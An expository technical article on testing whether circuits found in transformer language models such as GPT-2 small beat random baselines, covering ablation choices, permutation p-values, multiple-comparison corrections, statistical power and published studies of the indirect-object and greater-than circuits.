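# Testing Whether Transformer Circuits Carry More Causal Structure Than Chance

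## Circuits, edges and what a comparison with chance requires

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and much of it identifies circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They test the claim by disabling parts of the network and measuring how the output changes. Preserving most of the network's performance is not enough to show that a circuit is a real discovery, because almost any search over a network's parts returns something, and a random choice of parts might have scored as well.

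### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, which is higher the more likely that token is to come next. The components between input and output are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks), which process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each position that starts as an encoding of the token. Each component takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

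Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in the ninth layer receives the output of a head in the second layer as a separate term, even with six layers in between. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to components in all later layers, not only the next one. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus an input node and an output node. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has about 32,000 edges in the graph that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count between 1,324 and 80,581 edges for five models of the public Pythia family in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

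A circuit is a subgraph made up of the input and output nodes and some of the edges that connect them. The remaining edges form its complement, which can be far larger than the circuit. For one arithmetic-like task in GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept only 68 edges.

### Running a circuit on its own

For example, given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", GPT-2 small gives more probability to two-digit endings above 73. A natural score is the probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs the prompt with a corrupted version in which 1901 replaces 1973. The grammar and topic stay the same, but nearly every ending is now acceptable.

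Each component needs an input along every one of its edges, so a researcher cannot simply delete the complement and run what is left. Patching supplies a substitute value, and three choices are common. Zero ablation sends a vector of zeros. Mean ablation sends the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation sends the component's output on a different prompt, usually the corrupted one. With the corrupted prompt, the researcher runs the model on the 1901 prompt and stores all activations, then runs it on the 1973 prompt and sends the stored values along every edge outside the circuit. Only the circuit's edges can then carry the information that the war began in 73.

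Researchers disagree about this choice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used means instead of zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. Using a mean removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. Their task requires the model to pick the right name, so the mean erases which name a head is producing but preserves the fact that it is producing one. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. They also report an argument for it by Chan and colleagues (2022), that zeros and means both take the network too far from activations it could have.

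I doubt any of these is simply correct, because the type of patching partly defines the task, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. Under zero ablation, a circuit for picking names must include the components that determine that a name should come next, whereas under mean ablation it only has to choose between the names. The paper also distinguishes node patching, which changes what every later component receives, from edge patching, which changes only what one component receives from one other and is therefore the kind needed to test a claim about edges.

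### Why faithfulness needs a baseline

Faithfulness measures how closely the patched circuit reproduces the full model. One version is the circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's score. Other versions, for which lower is better, use the absolute difference between the two scores or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

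On the name task, the full GPT-2 small model gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one, on average, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues found recovers 87% of that difference. When Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit by patching edges instead of nodes, its median score rose well above 100%. Using resampled activations instead of means lowered the scores. The 87% therefore depends on the measuring procedure as well as the circuit.

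Even with the procedure settled, a faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret. The full graph is perfectly faithful to itself, so adding enough edges can always raise a circuit's score. Mean and resampling ablation leave much of the information outside the circuit in place. Search algorithms also select edges because keeping them raises the score. Shi and colleagues note that the significance of this circuit's faithfulness score is unclear without a reference point. A useful reference has to use the same prompts, patching and metric, so that their contribution is the same on both sides of the comparison.

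### Four things to randomise

The reference can come from scrambling different parts of the set-up, and each choice answers a different question.

| Randomised part | Kept as it was | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edges | Trained network, prompts, circuit size | Does this edge set do better than other sets of its size? |
| Direction or subspace | Trained network, component, number of dimensions | Does this direction in the activations carry the information better than an arbitrary one? |
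| Weights | Architecture, prompts, method of analysis | Does the result depend on what the network learned? |
| Labels or causal model | Trained network, inputs, method of analysis | Would the method have fitted a wrong explanation equally well? |

Random edges can be drawn in more than one way. Bayat Makou and colleagues draw them uniformly from the whole graph, without requiring that they connect. Shi and colleagues take random walks from the input node to the output node and add paths until the set is large enough. A small uniform sample will contain few unbroken routes from input to output, and a set with no such route cannot pass on anything about the clean prompt. Random paths are therefore likely to be a harder baseline for a circuit to beat.

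The second row applies when the claim concerns something finer than a whole component, for instance that a head stores a variable along one direction of its activation vector. Distributed alignment search, the main method for such claims, learns these directions by gradient descent. The obvious comparison is with a random direction that has the same number of dimensions, though only the learned direction has had the benefit of training.

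Randomising the weights removes everything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this null and lists milder variants: reinitialising a single block of layers, applying random rotations to an internal representation, or analysing a checkpoint from partway through training. Reinitialising one block, for example, keeps the learned token encodings, so it can show whether a result was already available from them. The paper also warns that an effect can be large compared with chance but no larger than the effect in a randomised network. Comparing only with random guessing would miss this problem.

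Shuffling the labels leaves the trained network unchanged but breaks the link between inputs and the answers the explanation assigns to them. A related control keeps the inputs and substitutes a causal model known to be false. If a flexible method still produces a good fit, its fit to the favoured causal model is weak evidence for that model.

The first row also differs from the last two in what the circuit is compared with. In the first row, a circuit found by a search is compared with edge sets chosen at random. Outperforming them shows that the search is better than random selection, but this is an easy test to pass, because the best of 10,000 random selections would usually pass it too. With randomised weights or labels, the researcher can rerun the whole search and compare one search result with another.

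### A p-value from random circuits

Take an invented network with 10,000 edges, in which a search returns a circuit of 200. On some task the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 3.0, with higher scores better. A researcher draws B = 999 random sets of 200 edges and scores each in the same way. Four of them reach 3.0 or more. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as good) / (B + 1) = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

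The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good under the null hypothesis that the circuit is one more draw from the same distribution as the random sets. This differs from the probability that the circuit is spurious.

The formula adds ones because, under that hypothesis, the circuit is another random draw. It and the 999 others would then be 1,000 draws from one distribution, and (ties aside) it would be equally likely to take any rank from first to thousandth. Its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5 in 1,000. Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive the same formula differently in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. For a given true tail probability, the number of null scores that beat the observed one follows a binomial distribution. Under the null, that tail probability is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging over it gives every count from 0 to B the same probability,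 1/(B + 1).

Leaving out the ones and reporting 4/999 makes little difference here, but in general it produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth show that with B random draws, the actual error rate at a threshold α is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. Leaving out the ones also gives a p-value of exactly zero whenever no random draw does as well, even though a finite number of draws can't rule out chance. In interpretability work, Shi and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether a circuit's complement still tracks the model's performance, and they leave out the ones by dividing the raw count by the number of permutations.

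*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) later proved when the corrected formula is exact for permutation tests. One condition is that the random permutations all differ effectively from each other and from the original arrangement. When repeats can occur, the formula slightly overstates p, which is the safer direction. For sets of 200 edges out of 10,000, repeats are too rare to matter.

Other tests test a different hypothesis. For instance, Shi and colleagues use a binomial test to assess whether a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, rather than whether it is a random draw.

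### How large the difference is

A p-value depends on both the size of the circuit's advantage over random sets and the number of sets drawn. With 19 random sets, it cannot go below 0.05, however good the circuit is. An effect size measures the advantage itself.

Suppose the 999 random circuits in the example have a mean score of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The raw gap between the tested circuit's score and this mean is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4, or 60% of the full model's score of 4.0. The z-score divides the gap by the standard deviation of the null scores, giving 2.4/0.8 = 3.0. If the null scores followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a p-value of about 0.0013, well below the 0.005 obtained by counting. But there is no reason to expect random circuits' scores to follow a bell curve. Most may miss the important edges and score near zero, while a few include them and score very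 well, so the p-value from counting is more trustworthy than the one converted from the z-score.

These measures can give sharply conflicting results. Suppose a second, hypothetical circuit, in another network whose full score is also 4.0, scores 0.9, while random sets average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. None of 999 random sets scores as high as the circuit, so p = 0.001, and the z-score is 6. By both numbers it looks stronger than the first circuit, yet its gap is 0.3, or 7.5% of the full model's score. For a given gap, the z-score grows as the spread of the null scores shrinks, and that spread is small when the random sets are disconnected and nearly all fail. The z-score should therefore be reported next to the raw gap.

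### Testing many edges at once

The comparison so far has involved one test of one circuit. Researchers often want to know which individual edges matter. That requires many tests, and their number creates a separate problem.

Let 1,000 edges be useless, and test each at the 0.05 threshold. About 50 will pass, because a 5% error rate applied 1,000 times produces about 50 errors. Fifty edges are enough for a respectable circuit diagram. On all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, the same procedure would yield up to 1,600 false positives. (The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues does not work this way. It removes edges whose effect falls below a fixed threshold, and earlier manual work had already found all 68 of the edges it kept.)

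An exhibit in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows the mechanism in an untrained network. It takes activations from a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model, on 300 film-review sentences and correlates many of their components with whether each review was positive. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. Correction for multiple comparisons is deliberately omitted, and the correlations, which are individually weak, would not be expected to survive it.

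The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 edges it becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The smallest p-value the formula can return is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of null draws, so reaching 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 draws. For 32,000 edges, it takes at least 639,999. With fewer draws, no edge can pass, however large its effect. Allowing p-values of zero does not solve this problem. Phipson and Smyth describe 30,000 inactive genes, each tested with 1,000 permutations, of which about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero and stay "significant" under any correction.

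The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the expected share of false positives among the edges that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than k × 0.05/m, and accepts the first k edges. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edges have p = 0.005 and the rest have large p-values. At rank 100 the limit is 100 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.005, so all 100 pass, and 199 null draws are enough to produce p-values that small. None would pass under Bonferroni. This advantage depends on several edges having small p-values. For a single real edge among 999 useless ones, the limit is about the same under either method, 0.00005.

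The choice of correction depends on the claim. A claim that every edge in a diagram matters requires a correction like Bonferroni, which Shi and colleagues apply when they test a circuit's edges one by one. For a screen that will feed into further experiments, a list with 5% expected errors is usually acceptable, and Benjamini–Hochberg can provide one. Bayat Makou and colleagues use it across their comparisons. Its standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests of edges that share a component may not meet that assumption.

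### When a test finds nothing

Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists. It depends heavily on the number of random sets drawn. If a circuit is better than 97% of random sets and is tested against 19 of them at the 0.05 threshold, it passes only if it beats all 19. The probability of that is 0.97 to the power 19, or about 56%, so the researcher would report no significant advantage nearly half the time. With 999 draws, the same circuit passes more than 99% of the time.

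A non-significant result can therefore mean either that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to detect one, and only the test's power can help to tell these apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues handle this well. Their main finding is that circuits extracted from prompts with rarer or more common words show no reliable sign of being specialised for those words. They add that their test has 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could well have missed smaller advantages.

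The difficulty is greater when a circuit passes a test by not being rejected. In two of Shi and colleagues' tests, the null hypothesis is the desirable outcome. One such hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance. Using too few prompts would then make a bad circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

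To show that two things are equivalent, a researcher first fixes a margin below which a difference would not matter, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the difference exceeds it. Suppose removing an edge changes a score by 0.02 and the margin is 0.1. A 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.05 lies inside the margin, which supports calling the edge negligible. If the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.34, the effect could be three times the margin. An ordinary test would find no significant effect in either case, because both intervals include zero.

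## The indirect-object circuit and the first controls

Miller and colleagues describe the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small as the most studied circuit in language models. Wang and colleagues published it in 2022 and tested it against three criteria they proposed for judging circuits. They compared it with a few alternatives, but not with random circuits. An automated search method published in 2023 included a control with scrambled weights. Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit in 2024.

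### The task

The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. The indirect object is the first name in ABBA prompts, like this example, and the second in BABA prompts. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%.

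Their ablations use average activations from a second set of prompts, the ABC set, which has the same templates but three unrelated names. No name appears twice in these prompts, so there is no right answer. They averaged separately for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

### Finding the 26 heads

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim the circuit does roughly this. They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Path patching replaces one head's output with its value on an ABC prompt, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target. These routes can pass through MLP layers but not other heads. If the logit difference between the two names falls sharply, the connection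 between the head and the target matters.

Wang and colleagues first searched for heads that affected the model's output and found three in layers 9 and 10 with large positive effects. They named these heads name movers because the heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it. They then searched for heads that affected the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head attends to, and found four more. They continued the search from those four and ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

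| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second mention, attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from the subject |
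| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Some of the evidence for these roles is stronger than the faithfulness score. For the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences in which the subject's first mention was in the other position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit. When they kept the position correct and changed only the subject's name, the difference fell to 2.45. The heads therefore transmit mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity. A generic disruption would be unlikely to reverse the sign of the logit difference.

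Surprisingly, knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and they call this cut-off arbitrary.

### Three criteria

The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit's average logit difference between the two names to be close to the full model's. The reported difference is 3.10 for the circuit, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This test leaves every MLP layer intact. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% reflects the circuit's 26 heads and the MLPs together.

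A faithful circuit can leave out redundant parts of the model. If a model has two independent mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads, where K is removed from both the circuit C and the model M. For example, if the three name movers were removed, a circuit without the backup heads would fail, but the full model would still work.

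Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets that a greedy search built head by head to maximize the mismatch. The random subsets and the classes produced small mismatches. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, which also happens to be 87% of the model's score. The circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own criterion, as they acknowledge.

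The third criterion, minimality, requires that for every head v there is a set K of other heads such that removing v after K changes the score by a large amount, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. This change was at least 1% of the model's score for every head, or about 0.04 in logit difference, but the researchers had to choose K carefully to show an effect for some heads. They did not report the change for heads outside the circuit with an equally favourable K, so it is unclear whether an arbitrary head would also reach 1%.

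### Which alternatives the paper tried

Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with a "naive" one that has 13 heads, half as many. It keeps the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, plus two induction and two duplicate token heads. Its gap from the full model is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it would be the better choice on faithfulness alone. The naive circuit did much worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but the two had similarly large mismatches under the greedy search. This comparison supports including the extra heads, but it can't show how either circuit compares with chance, because the naive circuit is a hand-picked part of the full one.

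Two other comparisons have proper controls. The first tests copying. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The second tests a prediction from the circuit. If the model relies on detecting repeats, mentioning the indirect object twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, which controls for the extra text, the error rate was only 0.4%.

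The paper's main experiments do not score random sets of 26 heads or repeat the analysis on a network with randomised weights. They use random subsets only to choose which heads to remove from the circuit, so these subsets don't provide a null distribution for it. Shi and colleagues later formally tested this circuit against random circuits.

### Automating the search

Path patching needed a researcher to choose each target and read the results. Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, automates that stage. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched graph's predictions and the full model's. Let H be the current graph and H′ the same graph without the edge.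 ACDC deletes the edge for good if

D(H′) − D(H) < τ,

where D is the divergence from the full model and τ is a threshold that the user sets. It then tests the next edge on the reduced graph.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so the damage from thousands of deletions can add up. It also doesn't show how often a useless edge would survive. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which the first had missed, but also many heads that the manual work had not documented.

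Each of ACDC's decisions depends on earlier ones, so the order in which it tests edges matters. If two edges are redundant, ACDC can delete the first without affecting the output, but must then keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where either of two heads was enough, and ACDC found only one of them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reported that changing only the order of heads within a layer, at the same threshold, produced substantially different circuits. A single ACDC circuit is therefore one of several the procedure could have returned.

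### The reset-network check

Conmy and colleagues also asked whether their search would find circuits that do not exist. They built "reset" networks from trained ones by shuffling each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension and shuffling each MLP's biases. This destroys the learned behaviour but leaves properties such as the average size of the activations largely unchanged. It is milder than starting from random weights, since it keeps the token embeddings, for example.

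They then ran ACDC and two other search methods on both kinds of network. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The clearest results are for induction, continuing a repeated sequence (after "A B … A", predict "B"), in a two-layer model with 305 edges. This model has no MLPs, so only the attention part of the shuffle applies. The score was the divergence between the predictions of the patched network and the original trained network. A low score on a reset network would mean the search had built the behaviour from scrambled parts.

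All three methods reached much lower divergence on the trained network, which suggests that they detect something the model has learned. But head importance scoring and subnetwork probing also lowered the divergence on the reset network when the ablation used zeros, and subnetwork probing lowered it somewhat with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

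The check also covers IOI and other tasks, where the reset networks' scores changed little as circuits grew. The paper is inconsistent about what the search optimised in these runs. A caption gives each task's own metric, but the appendix gives the divergence from the trained network.

This control was useful but easy to pass. The target is the trained network's output, which even the complete reset network cannot produce, so we should expect high divergence from almost any search. A harder control would test whether the search can find a small circuit that is faithful to the reset network's own output. Conmy and colleagues also present the comparison as plots, with no null distribution or p-value, so it is evidence about the search methods in general and not about any particular circuit.

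### What the 87% depends on

Besides switching from heads to edges and from means to resampled activations, Miller and colleagues varied four other details of the scoring.

| Change in the scoring | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Higher |
| Use activations from single ABC prompts instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only where the circuit allows it | Lower |
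| Score BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The first change bears most directly on claims about edges. Wang and colleagues drew a graph with specific connections, but they tested it by ablating heads. That leaves every connection among the 26 heads working, including ones missing from their graph, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. In an online post about the paper, Miller and colleagues report an average score of almost 150% when they also cut the connections missing from the graph. The circuit as drawn therefore separates the two names by more than the full model does, and is less faithful than the one Wang and colleagues tested.

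The number of ABC prompts used to compute the means also affects the score. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with means over only about four prompts, and larger sets gave higher scores. They suggest that a mean over a few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many only removes the information. The original experiments may have used so few prompts by accident. The public code for the task divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, and Miller and colleagues suspect that the original code did the same.

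The result in the last row of the table depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Neither result shows that the circuit is far from the model on both prompts. On the real task, some single prompts score above 10,000%. Because averages can miss such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most. They found that the IOI circuit's output differed from the model's even on ordinary prompts from the task.

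### Consequences for a random baseline

On prompts from a single template, Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of the same circuit recovers 79% of the logit difference (3.24 of 4.11). The scores for this nominally single circuit are now 79%, 87% and about 150%, so the procedure alone can change the score by tens of percentage points.

A baseline must therefore use exactly the same ablation as the circuit. To compare against the 87% figure, a researcher would draw random sets of 26 heads at specified token positions, leaving all connections among them and all MLPs intact. The researcher would also compute the means from the same ABC prompts, use the same mix of ABBA and BABA prompts, and average in the same order. Testing the circuit as a set of edges would require drawing random sets of edges and ablating edges for both the circuit and the random sets.

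Scores above 100% make it unclear which score is better. If higher is better, a circuit at 150% beats a random set at 60%. If the aim is to match the model, the random set wins, because it is 40 points from 100% and the circuit is 50 points away. This choice could turn a tiny p-value into a large one, so researchers should make it before they see the results. Even when they ablate the circuit and the random sets in the same way, the result may depend on which ablation they use. A circuit that beats random sets under mean ablation but not with resampled activations has passed a narrower test than the word "faithful" suggests.

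### What researchers still use in 2026

Much of this toolkit is still in use. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) keeps the ABBA and BABA prompts and the logit difference between the two names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the published head classes as its reference circuit and ablates with means from matching templates. Sensitivity to name order also persists. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on ABBA prompts has a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts but 0.20 on BABA prompts, and a circuit found on BABA prompts also does better on BABA.

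*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also uses the published circuit as outside evidence to test a theory developed on other models, because Wang and colleagues had assigned the heads their roles long before. *IBCircuit* (2026) judges a new search method by whether it recovers the circuit, which is more questionable. Miller and colleagues warned that such agreement can mislead if the reference circuit was found using a different kind of ablation.

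*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) replaces random sampling with a complete count for very small circuits. It studies OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models that a Stanford project trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. In GPT-2 small, no single head scores above 0.073 on the paper's measure and no pair scores above 0.466, so the smallest set that reaches 0.9 has three heads. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair reaches 0.9. It is possible to check every pair because 144 heads form only 10,296 of them. But the heads form more than 10²⁸ sets of 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, so researchers have to sample when they study circuits that large.

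## Six published circuits tested against random circuits

In 2024, Shi and colleagues ran five statistical tests on the IOI circuit and five others. Three strict tests check whether a circuit matches the model's performance, contains everything the model uses for the task and has no unnecessary edges. Two flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The four circuits from trained models fail most of the strict tests, but all four are more faithful than most random circuits, even those with 30% to 90% of the model's edges.

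### The six circuits

| Circuit | Model | Task | Values sent along edges outside the circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Pick the right one of two names | From prompts with other names |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Complete a year so that it comes after the start year | From prompts whose start year ends in 01 |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer without MLPs | Predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation | From prompts with other argument names |
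| Induction | Two-layer transformer without MLPs | Continue a repeated sequence | Zeros |
| Tracr-r | Compiled transformer | Reverse a short sequence | Zeros |
| Tracr-p | Compiled transformer | Give the proportion of x's so far | Zeros |

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the right circuit for the last two tasks is known in advance.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used path patching to find the greater-than circuit. On 10,000 prompts, the full model gives valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the prompt. The tenth and eleventh MLP layers then raise the probability of every later year, and the last one favours roughly the first 50 of these. When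 only the circuit's paths carried the real start year and the rest of the model received the 01 prompts, the difference was 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. With the two sets of inputs swapped, it fell to −36.6 points.

Hanna and colleagues also tried other circuits of similar size and location. Those sharing no heads or no MLPs with the original performed very badly. Once a circuit kept at least one of the original's paths intact, each further shared component improved performance. This is an early version of a random-circuit baseline, but they describe it in one short paragraph and give no scores, so it can't supply a null distribution. Shi and colleagues tested Conmy and colleagues' simplified version of the original circuit.

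In the docstring task, a function has the arguments load, size, files and last. Its documentation has already described load and size, so the model should continue with "files". Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) warned in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for patching software, they measured this by patching whole heads rather than the specific edges they had found. Testing the edges therefore provides new information about this circuit.

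Conmy and colleagues' automated search, ACDC, found the induction circuit. A typical prompt contains "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should continue with "ley".

### Matching the model's performance

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model. For each prompt, let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

H₀: |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε,

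with ε = 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The statistic is the distance between the observed share and one half. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if the true share were 60%, at the limit of what the null allows.

All four circuits from trained models fail. The IOI circuit outperforms the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. But the test uses only the sign of each difference, not its size. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail as badly as possible, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. For example, the greater-than circuit in its original form recovers about 89% of the model's average score, even though the version tested here almost always scores below the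 model.

A circuit passes this test when the null hypothesis is not rejected, so the result can depend on the number of prompts. For example, a circuit that wins on a quarter of prompts passes with 5 wins out of 20 (p ≈ 0.13) but fails with 25 wins out of 100 (p ≈ 0.001). This does not affect the four failures above, because too few prompts can only produce false passes.

The usual remedy, described in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), is to take as the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a set margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had the opposite problem, because with more than 11,000 paired trials it would have rejected exact equality even for trivial effects. It therefore reports the smallest margin within which the data support equivalence. If the same calculation were applied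 to a circuit that wins on exactly half of 20 prompts, the data would support equivalence only within about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to 2.6 points.

### Checking what remains outside the circuit

The null hypothesis of the independence test is that knowing which prompts the full model scores well on gives no information about which ones the complement scores well on. This should hold if the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task.

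Shi and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of prompts, HSIC compares how close their scores are in the complement with how close they are in the full model. If closeness in one is unrelated to closeness in the other, HSIC is near zero. Unlike ordinary correlation, it can also detect curved relationships. To get a p-value, they shuffle the model's scores among the prompts, recompute HSIC, and count how often the shuffled scores give a larger value than the real ones.

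| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | Pass |
| IOI | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fail |

The greater-than circuit has both the smallest HSIC and the smallest p-value. This can happen because HSIC depends on the scale of the scores and the chosen kernel width, so its values aren't comparable between tasks. Some information about the task probably remains outside three of the circuits, but the table gives no usable effect size, so we can't tell whether it is enough to matter. The high p-value for induction is consistent with independence but does not establish it.

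*Query Circuits* (2025) removes the circuits it found for individual questions and scores the faithfulness of what remains, called the complement. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, both the complements and randomly built circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 instead of zero. The random circuits' scores show that a broken model can reach this level, so the complements' nonzero scores alone don't imply that the original circuits missed something.

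### Inflated circuits and unnecessary edges

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed to know how much removing a useless edge changes a circuit's score. They did not know which edges in the candidate circuit were useless, so they made an "inflated circuit" by adding a random path from input to output with at least one new edge. They then removed one of the new edges at random, measured the change in score, and repeated the process with other paths. This gave 10,000 reference edges for each of the two GPT-2 small circuits and 1,000 for each of the others.

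Let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in score when edge e is removed from circuit C. For an edge e* of the candidate circuit C*, and a random new edge e′ of an inflated circuit C′, the null hypothesis is

H₀: P(δ(e*, C*) > δ(e′, C′)) > 0.9.

The hypothesis is that the edge has a larger effect than more than 90% of the added edges. Rejecting this hypothesis marks the edge as unnecessary, and one such edge is enough for the whole circuit to fail.

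The Bonferroni correction makes discoveries harder. In this test a discovery is a useless edge, so the correction helps the circuit, though only slightly with 10,000 reference edges. When only one edge is tested, the test judges it useless if its effect exceeds fewer than about 8,950 of the reference effects. For a circuit with 1,000 edges, that threshold drops to about 8,880. The test would then miss a useless edge, whose effect is equally likely to have any rank among the reference effects, about 11% of the time. It is unlikely to miss several useless edges together.

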